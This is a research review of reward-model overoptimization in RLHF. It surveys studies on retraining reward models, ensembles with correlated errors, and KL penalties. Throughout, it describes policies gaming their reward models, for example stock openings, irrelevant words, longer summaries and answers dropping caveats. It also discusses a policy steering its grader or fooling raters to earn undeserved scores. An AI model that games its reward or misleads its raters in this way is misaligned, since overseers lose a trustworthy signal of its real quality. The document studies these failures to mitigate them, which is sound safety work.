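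Standard algorithms such as PPO treat the reward model as fixed and maximize only its score, r. They omit the steering term, which Gauthier and colleagues simplify by considering only a response's effect on its own score. If the reward model trains on squared error, the term becomes −(r − U)·s, where U is the response's true quality and s measures how easily its score moves. The term is negative when the reward model overrates the response and positive when it underrates it.

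Take two responses with s = 0.5. The first scores 8 but should score 5, so its effective reward is 8 − 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The second scores 6 but should score 7, so its effective reward is 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5. A policy that looked ahead would rank them equally, while an ordinary optimizer scores the worse one two points higher. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected that error, the policy has found another.

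A policy that takes account of its influence on its grader behaves better in the model because the labels there are accurate, so an overrated response soon loses its advantage. But the full steering term rewards anything that raises later scores, whether or not the policy deserves them. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model to overrate it. If the policy could fool the raters, looking ahead would help it earn scores it doesn't deserve.

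The derivation assumes that the reward model's training loss is *strongly convex*, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The formula tracks how the best-fitting reward model changes with the data, and without strong convexity there may be no single best fit. The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points along one of their training runs, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula (their average cosine similarity was 0.956, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the approximation looks usable in that simulation, even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply there.

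In the same simulation, the policy chooses ten numbers, and true quality peaks at one combination. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. With ordinary retraining, the policy moved toward the peak at first and then drifted away. This collapse largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units. The small network also came close to the best result when it trained on every past sample, although going from the 1 most recent sample to the 500 most recent didn't reliably help. So the collapse is worst when a small reward model trains on only a few recent samples, which agrees with Wolf's finding that keeping all the labels is worthwhile.

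It's hard to know which side of that line a production reward model falls on. A network of 256-unit layers has ample capacity to fit a single peak in ten dimensions, but nobody has a comparable measure of how complicated human judgments of a legal brief are.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, over 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate responses, the reward model chose one, and both models trained on it. A separate model compared the finished policies on 817 questions about common misconceptions. With the correction, the policy won 63.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. That version requires the true quality of each candidate, which a developer wouldn't have. A practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update. It won 54.6%, with 374 ties.

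This is weak evidence about real training. The team trained only the reward model's final layer, which limits its capacity and so makes collapse more likely. The simulated human was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B that preferred whatever text it found most predictable. Since the policy started as the same model, a correction based on those preferences pulls it back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. Some of the 63.2% may come from this pull. The comparisons are also between trained policies, so they don't show whether ordinary retraining left the model worse than at the start.

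### When accurate labels teach the wrong lesson

A policy can steer its reward model without foresight, even if every label is correct. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a policy by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing "can you", roughly half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

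In 41% of the resulting pairs, the winner mentioned AI and the loser didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. The figures for human raters were similar, at 36% and 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. The reward model still learned to favour it, because a comparison records only which answer won, not why. Training with PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

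Hahm and colleagues list retraining over several rounds among the remedies that failed to solve this without making the answers worse. A likely reason is that once every answer mentions AI, both answers in each new pair contain the word, so the new labels can't show whether it matters. The old labels still suggest that it does, so keeping them preserves the error, even though keeping them was the best choice in Wolf's experiment. A developer could break the link by editing the word out of some answers and having raters compare the two versions, but would first have to notice the habit.

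The team created this policy deliberately, and the effect disappeared when they made the two kinds of answer equally good. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an irrelevant habit.

### Ten times fewer labels

The most optimistic results come from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters and up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had trained on real human choices, played the part of the human rater. The team compared four schemes:

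- **Offline:** collect all the labels on the original policy's outputs, fit one reward model and optimize against it.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, fit a new reward model to all the labels so far, train a new policy from the original model, and collect the next batch from that policy.
- **Online:** update both models a little after every 64 labels.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but ask the rater about the pairs that would teach the reward model most.

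The information-directed scheme chooses those pairs by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. From 16 responses to a prompt, it selects the pair on which the predictions vary most. On a question about the sentiment of a passage, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed scheme matched the offline scheme with 200,000. The periodic and online schemes also clearly beat the offline one. Wolf's experiment left open whether labels on new outputs help more than additional labels on old ones. The periodic result shows that they do, at least with this rater, because the periodic and offline schemes can use the same number of labels and differ only in which model's outputs the rater sees.

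Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used this way would match a billion offline labels. This projection extrapolates the new method's fitted curve to at least five times as many labels as the experiment had, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many.

Earlier online algorithms would improve for a while and then, in the team's word, "tank". Saving an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but reduced performance. The team solved this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. Without the constant, the signal for each response in a pair is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer it. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. A constant of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces the policy's responses slightly more than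 it suppresses them.

The team doesn't explain the collapse. It could have been caused by overoptimization or by unstable training that had little to do with flaws in the reward model. A plot of the reward model's scores would help to tell these apart. If the scores kept rising while the win rate fell, overoptimization would be the better explanation.

For the same reason, this experiment is better evidence about the cost of labels than about overoptimization. The team saved checkpoints of the offline policy throughout training and kept the one that the simulated rater liked best on a set of test prompts. This treats the baseline fairly but leaves out any decline after the peak. The simulated rater also graded the final policies, so its choices included random noise but no consistent error relative to the final grade. Human raters have biases that such an experiment can't detect.

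### Retraining without new labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers update the reward model during training without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy uses to predict each word. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred.

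On a standard set of preference comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and one of the training algorithms, the win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. The hidden states seem essential, because updating only the scoring layer, with the reward model's own scores as labels, gave a chat win rate of 31.0% and lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 75% to 67%.

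*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, SAVE, which needs no hidden states. SAVE learns the average score that the policy earns on each prompt, ignores responses that score close to that average, and trains the reward model to move the other scores further above or below it. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses instead produced almost no gain. When the two were equally good, the reward model was still trained to score one above the other, so it learned superficial differences.

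A policy trained from scratch against the finished SAVE reward model scored higher on the chat benchmark than one trained alongside the reward model. The scores were 54.2% and 53.3% with the larger of two policies, and 20.2% and 17.9% with the smaller. This fits with Wolf's finding about resets. R2M produced smaller gains in the SAVE experiments than in those by Huang and colleagues. With the smaller policy, it raised the length-corrected win rate by about one point but lowered the uncorrected rate by three.

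Neither method brings in new information about what people want. If the reward model overrates a trick, responses that use it score highly and become "preferred" responses, so the update makes the error worse. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues warn that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without outside human preferences. They also describe a risk that policy and evaluator settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". The accuracy figures for R2M and SAVE can't rule this out because they were measured on fixed benchmarks, not on tricks the current policy has discovered.

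### Retraining on known hacks

The largest policy in any of these experiments had 35 billion parameters, and retraining didn't prevent it from hacking its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained it on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. With a fixed reward model, the counselling policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing policy's score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, while the reward model's scores kept rising. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

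The team then retrained the reward model on the bad behaviors they had found, but the policy still hacked it. This is a harder test than checking whether a reward model can recognize old hacks, since a new round of optimization can find different ones. The result doesn't show that repeated retraining would fail, because a reward model trained on a list of past hacks may still have learned little about the policy's current behavior.

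The paper's alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for suspicious patterns, and may add one new penalty. A second model checks every response against the current list and subtracts half a point for each match. With Dynalize, both policies did better than the fixed reward model's best checkpoint, but their scores still fell slightly by the end of training, from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 for counselling and from 62.1 to 60.5 for writing.

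Part of the advantage may come from reading many responses together. A single reply that starts with "Okay" or mentions a goblin is fine, so a rater who sees one pair has no reason to mark it down, and a reward model trained on such pairs won't learn to penalize it. A model that reads 32 responses can detect that most of them start the same way.

### What divides the optimistic and pessimistic results

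The experiments don't support the idea that retraining the reward model more often is better. Wolf's reward models changed only a few times and the loop worked well, while some schemes that updated constantly collapsed. What the developer keeps between updates seems to matter more than how often they retrain.

| Experiment | Labels in each update | Policy between updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
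| Wolf and colleagues | All so far | Reset | A little overoptimization remains |
| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed-size sample from all rounds | Continued | Gold reward no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | All so far | Reset | Clearly beats offline |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | Latest 64 | Continued | Collapses without the added constant |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Latest 50 | Continued | Collapses |
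| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | All so far | Continued | Comes close to the best result |
| Gauthier and colleagues, large network | Latest 50 | Continued | Largely avoids collapse |

The failures all come from schemes that kept training the same policy without resetting it and used a limited set of labels. Keeping all the labels or using a larger reward model was enough to prevent collapse in Gauthier's simulation, and changing the training signal was enough in Asghari's. These experiments differ in too many ways to establish a general rule, but a university group could test the pattern cheaply by varying resets and label history separately in one setup. The answer would be useful because developers have reasons to choose the risky combination in large runs. Resetting a policy wastes expensive training, and old labels on much weaker outputs can seem not worth keeping.

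Retraining can fix a reward model's errors only if the model has enough capacity. If it is too simple, correcting its scores for one kind of response will distort its scores for another. Larger reward models should reduce this problem, although the responses they have to judge are also getting more complicated.

The most important difference between these experiments and frontier training is the labels. In Wolf's and Asghari's experiments, the rater is also the final judge, so a reward model that copies the rater perfectly solves the problem by definition. Hahm's experiment shows that accurate labels aren't always enough even in that case. With human raters, the labels may also be inaccurate.

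### Raters who know less than the policy

None of these experiments used a rater weaker than the policy. Wolf's rater was 17 times the size of the policy, Asghari's was far larger than Gemma, and in the Llama experiment the two were the same size. Asghari and colleagues expect that as AI advances, comparing responses will become "too challenging for humans".

If weaker raters made only random mistakes, developers could compensate by buying more labels, but the number needed rises quickly as accuracy falls. Suppose raters pick the better response 90% of the time on familiar material but only 60% of the time on difficult material. If their mistakes are independent, reaching 90% on the difficult material takes a majority vote among about 40 of them. Even if each label were ten times cheaper, the vote would cost more than a single label from a rater who is right 90% of the time.

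Shared mistakes are worse, because no number of votes will remove them. If most raters miss a subtle error in a long proof and prefer the proof for its confident style, each round of retraining teaches the reward model to prefer it too. The reward model comes to agree more closely with the raters, as it did in Wolf's experiment, while the raters' judgments move further from the truth. Someone who tracked only the raters' approval would conclude that the loop was working, when retraining had turned overoptimization into the more basic problem of a reward that measures the wrong thing.

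Researchers could study this without a frontier model. They could take the 9-billion-parameter policy from Asghari's experiment, get the labels from a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, and use the Gemini-based scorer only for evaluation. If the small model's scores kept rising over several rounds while the large scorer's scores peaked and fell, retraining would only have postponed the problem. Success would be less conclusive than failure, because a small language model doesn't make the same mistakes as a tired expert.

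Asghari and colleagues suggest giving raters help from AI, for example by having them check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better. This could make difficult comparisons manageable, but the explanation can also mislead raters who rely on it, especially if the policy under training wrote it. The experiment should therefore compare raters with and without this help.

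## Do ensembles of reward models hold up against capable policies?

Ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization in small experiments, but they can't prevent it when all the members make the same mistake. The largest policy of known size in the main tests had 7 billion parameters, so the tests are weak evidence about frontier models. The evidence on how often reward models and other language models make the same mistakes is better, and it suggests that ensembles delay overoptimization more than they prevent it.

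### Three ways to combine the scores

In an ensemble, several reward models score the same response, and the developer has to turn their scores into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for doing this with k reward models:

- mean: add the k scores and divide by k
- minimum: take the lowest of the k scores
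- penalized mean: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the k scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts

The mean reduces errors that differ between members, because these partly cancel, but it offers little protection if one member is wildly wrong. The minimum protects against that case, since a response scores well only if every member rates it highly, but each score then depends entirely on the member that gives the lowest rating. The penalized mean lowers the scores of responses on which the members disagree, assuming that disagreement is a sign of error.

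Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score a sound response 1.8, while four score a trick response 1 and the fifth scores it 6. The trick response has a mean score of 2, so averaging ranks it above the sound response. Taking the minimum ranks it below, with a score of 1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also ranks it below, since the variance is 4 and λ = 0.5 gives a score of 0. But if all five models score another trick response 3, it scores 3 under all three rules and ranks above the sound response.

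### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used much the same design as Gao's 2022 experiment, but with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. To mimic human raters, who often disagree about a quarter of the time, the team also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

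In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting responses by the minimum or penalized mean of the ensemble's scores led to no overoptimization, but the plain mean still led to some when the labels were noisy.

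In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum or penalized mean reward reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it until a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was added. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger, which reduced performance a lot. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, and most of the benefit came from the first four or five members.

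These results are encouraging, but the flipped labels were random, whereas human raters often share the same mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using preferences from real people. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 models differing only in random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

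They also had to fix a problem with taking the minimum. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. One member could then always give the lowest score just because of its constant. To prevent this, the team added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

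On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. Yet two with different pretraining seeds picked a different winner out of 16 responses more than half the time, so there was real diversity for an ensemble to use. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with best-of-N and the largest reward models, the policy's summaries beat those of the starting model this often:

| Reward | Win rate |
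|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In the reinforcement learning experiments, a larger T5 reward model judged the policy's outputs. Its scores fell during optimization for many single reward models and for many of the ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. For ensembles with different pretraining seeds, scores fell only with the smallest reward models. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, found more reward hacking. A gold scorer can also share an ensemble's mistakes, and experiments that rely on it will then make the ensemble look better than it is.

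Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. The assistant policy learned to answer in lists, which made up about 8% of responses in the preference data but roughly half of the policy's responses. Summarization policies trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. In each case, training against an ensemble produced the same habit as training against a single reward model.

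### What researchers have tested since

Training five large reward models from separate pretraining runs is very expensive, so later work has mostly made ensembles cheaper. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and lists many versions that train only small components on top of one pretrained model. Asghari's 100 small networks, used to choose which pairs to label, are also added to a single reward model. These designs cost less but lose the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein's experiment.

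In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues built an ensemble of reward models using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a pretrained model unchanged and trains small extra matrices, often less than 1% of the model's size. They found that a plain LoRA ensemble estimated uncertainty poorly, probably because its members were too similar, so they added a training term that pushes the members' matrices apart. They then subtracted from the reward a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores.

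Their larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for both the policy and the reward model, and they report that the method was effective against overoptimization. However, the gold scorer had only 3 billion parameters. They chose it because it was trained on more data than the reward model, but a smaller scorer may well miss the same flaws that the reward model misses.

*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members share everything except the final scoring layer. This fits the general pattern that ensembles help more when their members have less in common.

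Reward models in an ensemble can share a weakness even when they come from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models that the answer was correct: Qwen (the policy itself), Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but in both cases the reward kept rising late in training while accuracy fell. The policy had found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. This isn't the hardest possible test of a mixed ensemble, because the evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and one of them was the policy.

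Outside information worked better. When the policy was the only evaluator of its own outputs, giving it the correct answer on 1% of prompts was enough to prevent the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

### How much a correlated ensemble can do

A short calculation shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality plus an error with variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation r. Each error then has a shared part with variance r·s², which is the same for every member, and an individual part with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging k members leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by k:

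error variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The members disagree only because of their individual parts. If the variance of their scores is computed with the usual divisor k − 1, its expected value is

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)

Coste's formula divides by k instead of k − 1, which multiplies the result by (k − 1)/k, but the shared part cancels in both cases.

If five reward models have errors with variance s² and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their scores lowers the error variance only to 0.68 s², so the typical error shrinks by less than a fifth. With infinitely many models, the variance would fall to 0.6 s². Penalizing disagreement doesn't help with the remaining error, because all the models share it and disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share.

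Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal the error that all members share. If every member overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and rated accurately. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

They also derive a limit on how much best-of-N selection can exploit the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·ln N) on average, where v is the error variance of the combined score. This excludes any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Halving v lets a developer square N without raising the bound. The table applies the bound to several ensembles.

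| Error correlation r | Members k | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | N with the same bound as N = 1,000 for one reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 s² | 1.0 s² | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.44 s² | 0.7 s² | 6.6 million |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.68 s² | 0.4 s² | 26,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.60 s² | 0.4 s² | 93,000 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.92 s² | 0.1 s² | 1,800 |

The correlation between the reward models in an ensemble matters much more than the number of models. Five independent models would be practically impossible to exploit by sampling. At a correlation of 0.6, five models allow about 26 times as many samples as one, and going to 100 models raises that by less than a factor of four.

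A correlation near 0.6 between reward models' errors is plausible. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned judge. Whenever that judge was wrong, all four reward models appeared to be wrong in the same direction.

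Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, and none of the more complicated ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain mean. The policy that wrote the solutions was very weak. It had only 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of the problems.

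*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for policies that perfectly optimize the reward under a KL penalty. As a developer adds reward models from the same training process, the policy's true performance approaches what it would be if the policy optimized the average of the reward models that process produces. If that average is biased, the policy learns the bias.

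### Why harder search ends up in the shared errors

Adding reward models to an ensemble also changes which errors a policy can exploit, because averaging shrinks the members' individual errors but not the ones they share. If quality and errors are all normally distributed, the error in the highest-scoring response splits into shared and individual parts in proportion to their variances. With r = 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of that error for a single reward model and 88% (0.6 of 0.68) for the mean of five.

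Training makes this worse because the policy can try many kinds of response and repeat whatever works. Suppose one trick in ten fools any given reward model. If five reward models failed independently, only one trick in 100,000 would fool them all. But if a tenth of the tricks that fool one model also fool the other four, one in 100 would fool them all. A weak policy that tries a few dozen tricks would probably find none of these, but a policy that tries thousands would almost certainly find one. Training would then keep making that trick more common, because no model gives it a low score.

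A disagreement penalty steers the policy towards outputs that the ensemble members agree on, which is safe only if they are right when they agree. In Coste's experiment with noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalized mean.

Ensembles may not hold up far from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples unlike anything in the training data. For example, every model in an ensemble can still favor length in summaries twice as long as any it has seen. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the errors stay within the same limits as the search continues.

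Like human raters, all the reward models in an ensemble may lack the information needed to detect a frontier model's mistakes, however different their pretraining was. The correlation r could therefore rise as the policy becomes more capable than the reward models.

### Do different model families fail in the same places?

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public comparison of reward models from different families. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of responses, each with one sound answer and one flawed answer that looks just as good. Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers prepared the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to contain a single kind of flaw while keeping its length about the same, and law students reviewed the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

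Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models gave the sound answer the higher score 67.5% to 84.1% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The largest model, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, behind two Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how well a reward model resists these tricks, although the 20-billion InternLM2 model scored about ten points higher than the 1.8-billion one.

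The reward models' weak spots overlap heavily. For each model, the team used a small training set to find the three or four worst of the eight professional categories. Two categories made the list for all eight models: answers that leave out part of a legal test, and answers that drop necessary caveats. A third, answers padded with irrelevant citations, made it for seven. If weak spots were random, a given category would make all eight lists about three times in 1,000. Results on the separate test pairs are very similar.

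| Kind of flaw | Lowest of the eight models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Drops necessary caveats | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| Cites made-up sources | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87% | 97% | 100% |

*Share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the sound answer.*

An ensemble looks much more useful against fake citations than against missing caveats. Two of the eight reward models usually preferred the answer with fake citations, but the other six caught them at least 84% of the time. With missing caveats, even the best model got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong.

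The error correlation can't be calculated from these figures, because two reward models that are each right 60% of the time might fail on the same pairs or on different ones. A majority vote of nine such models would be right 73% of the time if their failures were independent, but only 60% if they always failed together. Liu and colleagues don't report which pairs each model got wrong, but running the eight open models on the benchmark would show this and take very little computing. The flawed answers came from a model following instructions, and a policy trained against these reward models would probably find worse ones.

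HARVE is a way to repair known flaws in a reward model. The models it applies to score a response by multiplying their internal description of it (a long list of numbers) by a fixed list of weights. HARVE takes pairs where the model scores a flawed answer above a sound one, averages the difference between the descriptions of the flawed and sound answers, and removes the part of the weights that rewards this difference. On the weakest categories, this raised the preference for sound answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points without retraining. It slightly lowered performance on the other categories for three of the eight models.

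A developer could apply this repair to every member of an ensemble and so remove a shared error, which adding members can't do. But someone has to identify the flaw and collect examples first. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired reward models, so a policy might still exploit a different flaw.

Studies of other tasks also find that language models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote explain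 part of that gap, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. If that also holds for reward models, a larger proportion of the members' mistakes would be shared as the members became more accurate. An ensemble would then help less at frontier scale than it does in small experiments. Eisenstein's reward models are a partial counterexample, because those with different pretraining seeds still disagreed at 3 billion parameters.

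### The measurement that would decide it

We don't yet know how strongly the errors of different reward models correlate on responses from a capable policy after heavy optimization. A laboratory could measure this with the saved checkpoints and human ratings it would need anyway to plot the gold reward. It would score the same responses with several reward models built on different pretrained models, put the scores on the same scale as the ratings, subtract the rating from each score, and calculate the correlation between these errors.

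The policy should have trained against the whole ensemble. If it trained against only one member, it would mostly exploit that member's individual errors, and the correlation between members' errors would be misleadingly low. The sample should also include responses from early checkpoints. If every late response contains the same trick, the error the members share is constant across those responses, and a correlation calculated from them alone would miss it.

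Errors in the ratings matter too, because subtracting a rating that is too low makes every reward model's score look too high. Afrin and Shihab show how to correct for this with two sets of ratings whose errors are unrelated. The laboratory measures one reward model's errors against the first set and the other's against the second, so that mistakes in the ratings no longer look like errors the models share. For mathematics, an answer checker could supply one set and experts the other.

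If the correlation stayed near 0.3 late in training, five members would reduce the error variance as much as 2.3 independent ones, and paying for separately pretrained reward models could be worthwhile. At 0.9, they would reduce it only as much as 1.1 independent ones, and the money would be better spent on fresh labels from people who can judge the work. University researchers could run a first version with open reward models and an open policy. A high correlation there would be a strong warning, but a low one would be less informative because a more capable policy could still find mistakes that every member misses.

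## Do limits on how far the policy may move hold up?

In small experiments, limits on how far a policy may move from its starting point prevent the worst results of overoptimization. The most common limit is a KL penalty, but in the closest comparison it did no better than stopping training at the right moment. Such limits are harder to use in long reinforcement learning runs, because a policy that learns a lot has to move a long way.

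Wang and colleagues group several of these methods together in their survey of reward hacking because each restricts how hard a developer optimizes an imperfect proxy. The main methods differ in what they limit and in what the developer needs to know.

| Method | What it limits | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from a reference policy | A suitable penalty strength |
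| Early stopping | Amount of training | Gold scores during the run |
| Reward caps | Score on each part of the reward | The score at which each part stops being useful |
| Support constraint | Use of tokens that are rare in the reward model's training data | A cut-off for "rare" |
| Hedged best-of-N | How strongly selection favours the top proxy score | Gold scores for a sample of responses |

### How a KL penalty works

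With a KL penalty, the developer trains the policy to maximize

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation. The reward model scores the finished response, while the penalty applies to every token. Each token costs β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. A token that has become twice as probable costs 0.69β, and one that has become less probable earns a little back.

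The policy that exactly maximizes this objective gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy uses some trick in one response in a million, the trick adds one point to the reward, and all responses otherwise score the same. With β = 0.1, the trick's weight grows about 22,000-fold and it appears in 2% of responses. With β = 0.05, the weight grows 485-million-fold and the trick appears in 99.8%. Halving β can therefore remove nearly all the protection.

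The same calculation applies to a rare response that deserves its extra point. The penalty depends only on how much more probable a response has become, so a stronger penalty suppresses both tricks and good responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that raising β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that weakened only the updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward.

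### Penalty or early stopping?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, in runs where the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in its other experiments.

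They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Their runs without a penalty were also partly constrained, because PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows its drift from the starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the team didn't know why.

A recent experiment with larger models gave a similar result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores. The policies hacked the reward in similar ways at every value of β. A much stronger penalty would have prevented the hacking, but only by preventing most learning.

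Other results look more favourable to such limits. Coste's ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization completely. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model whose true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with one.

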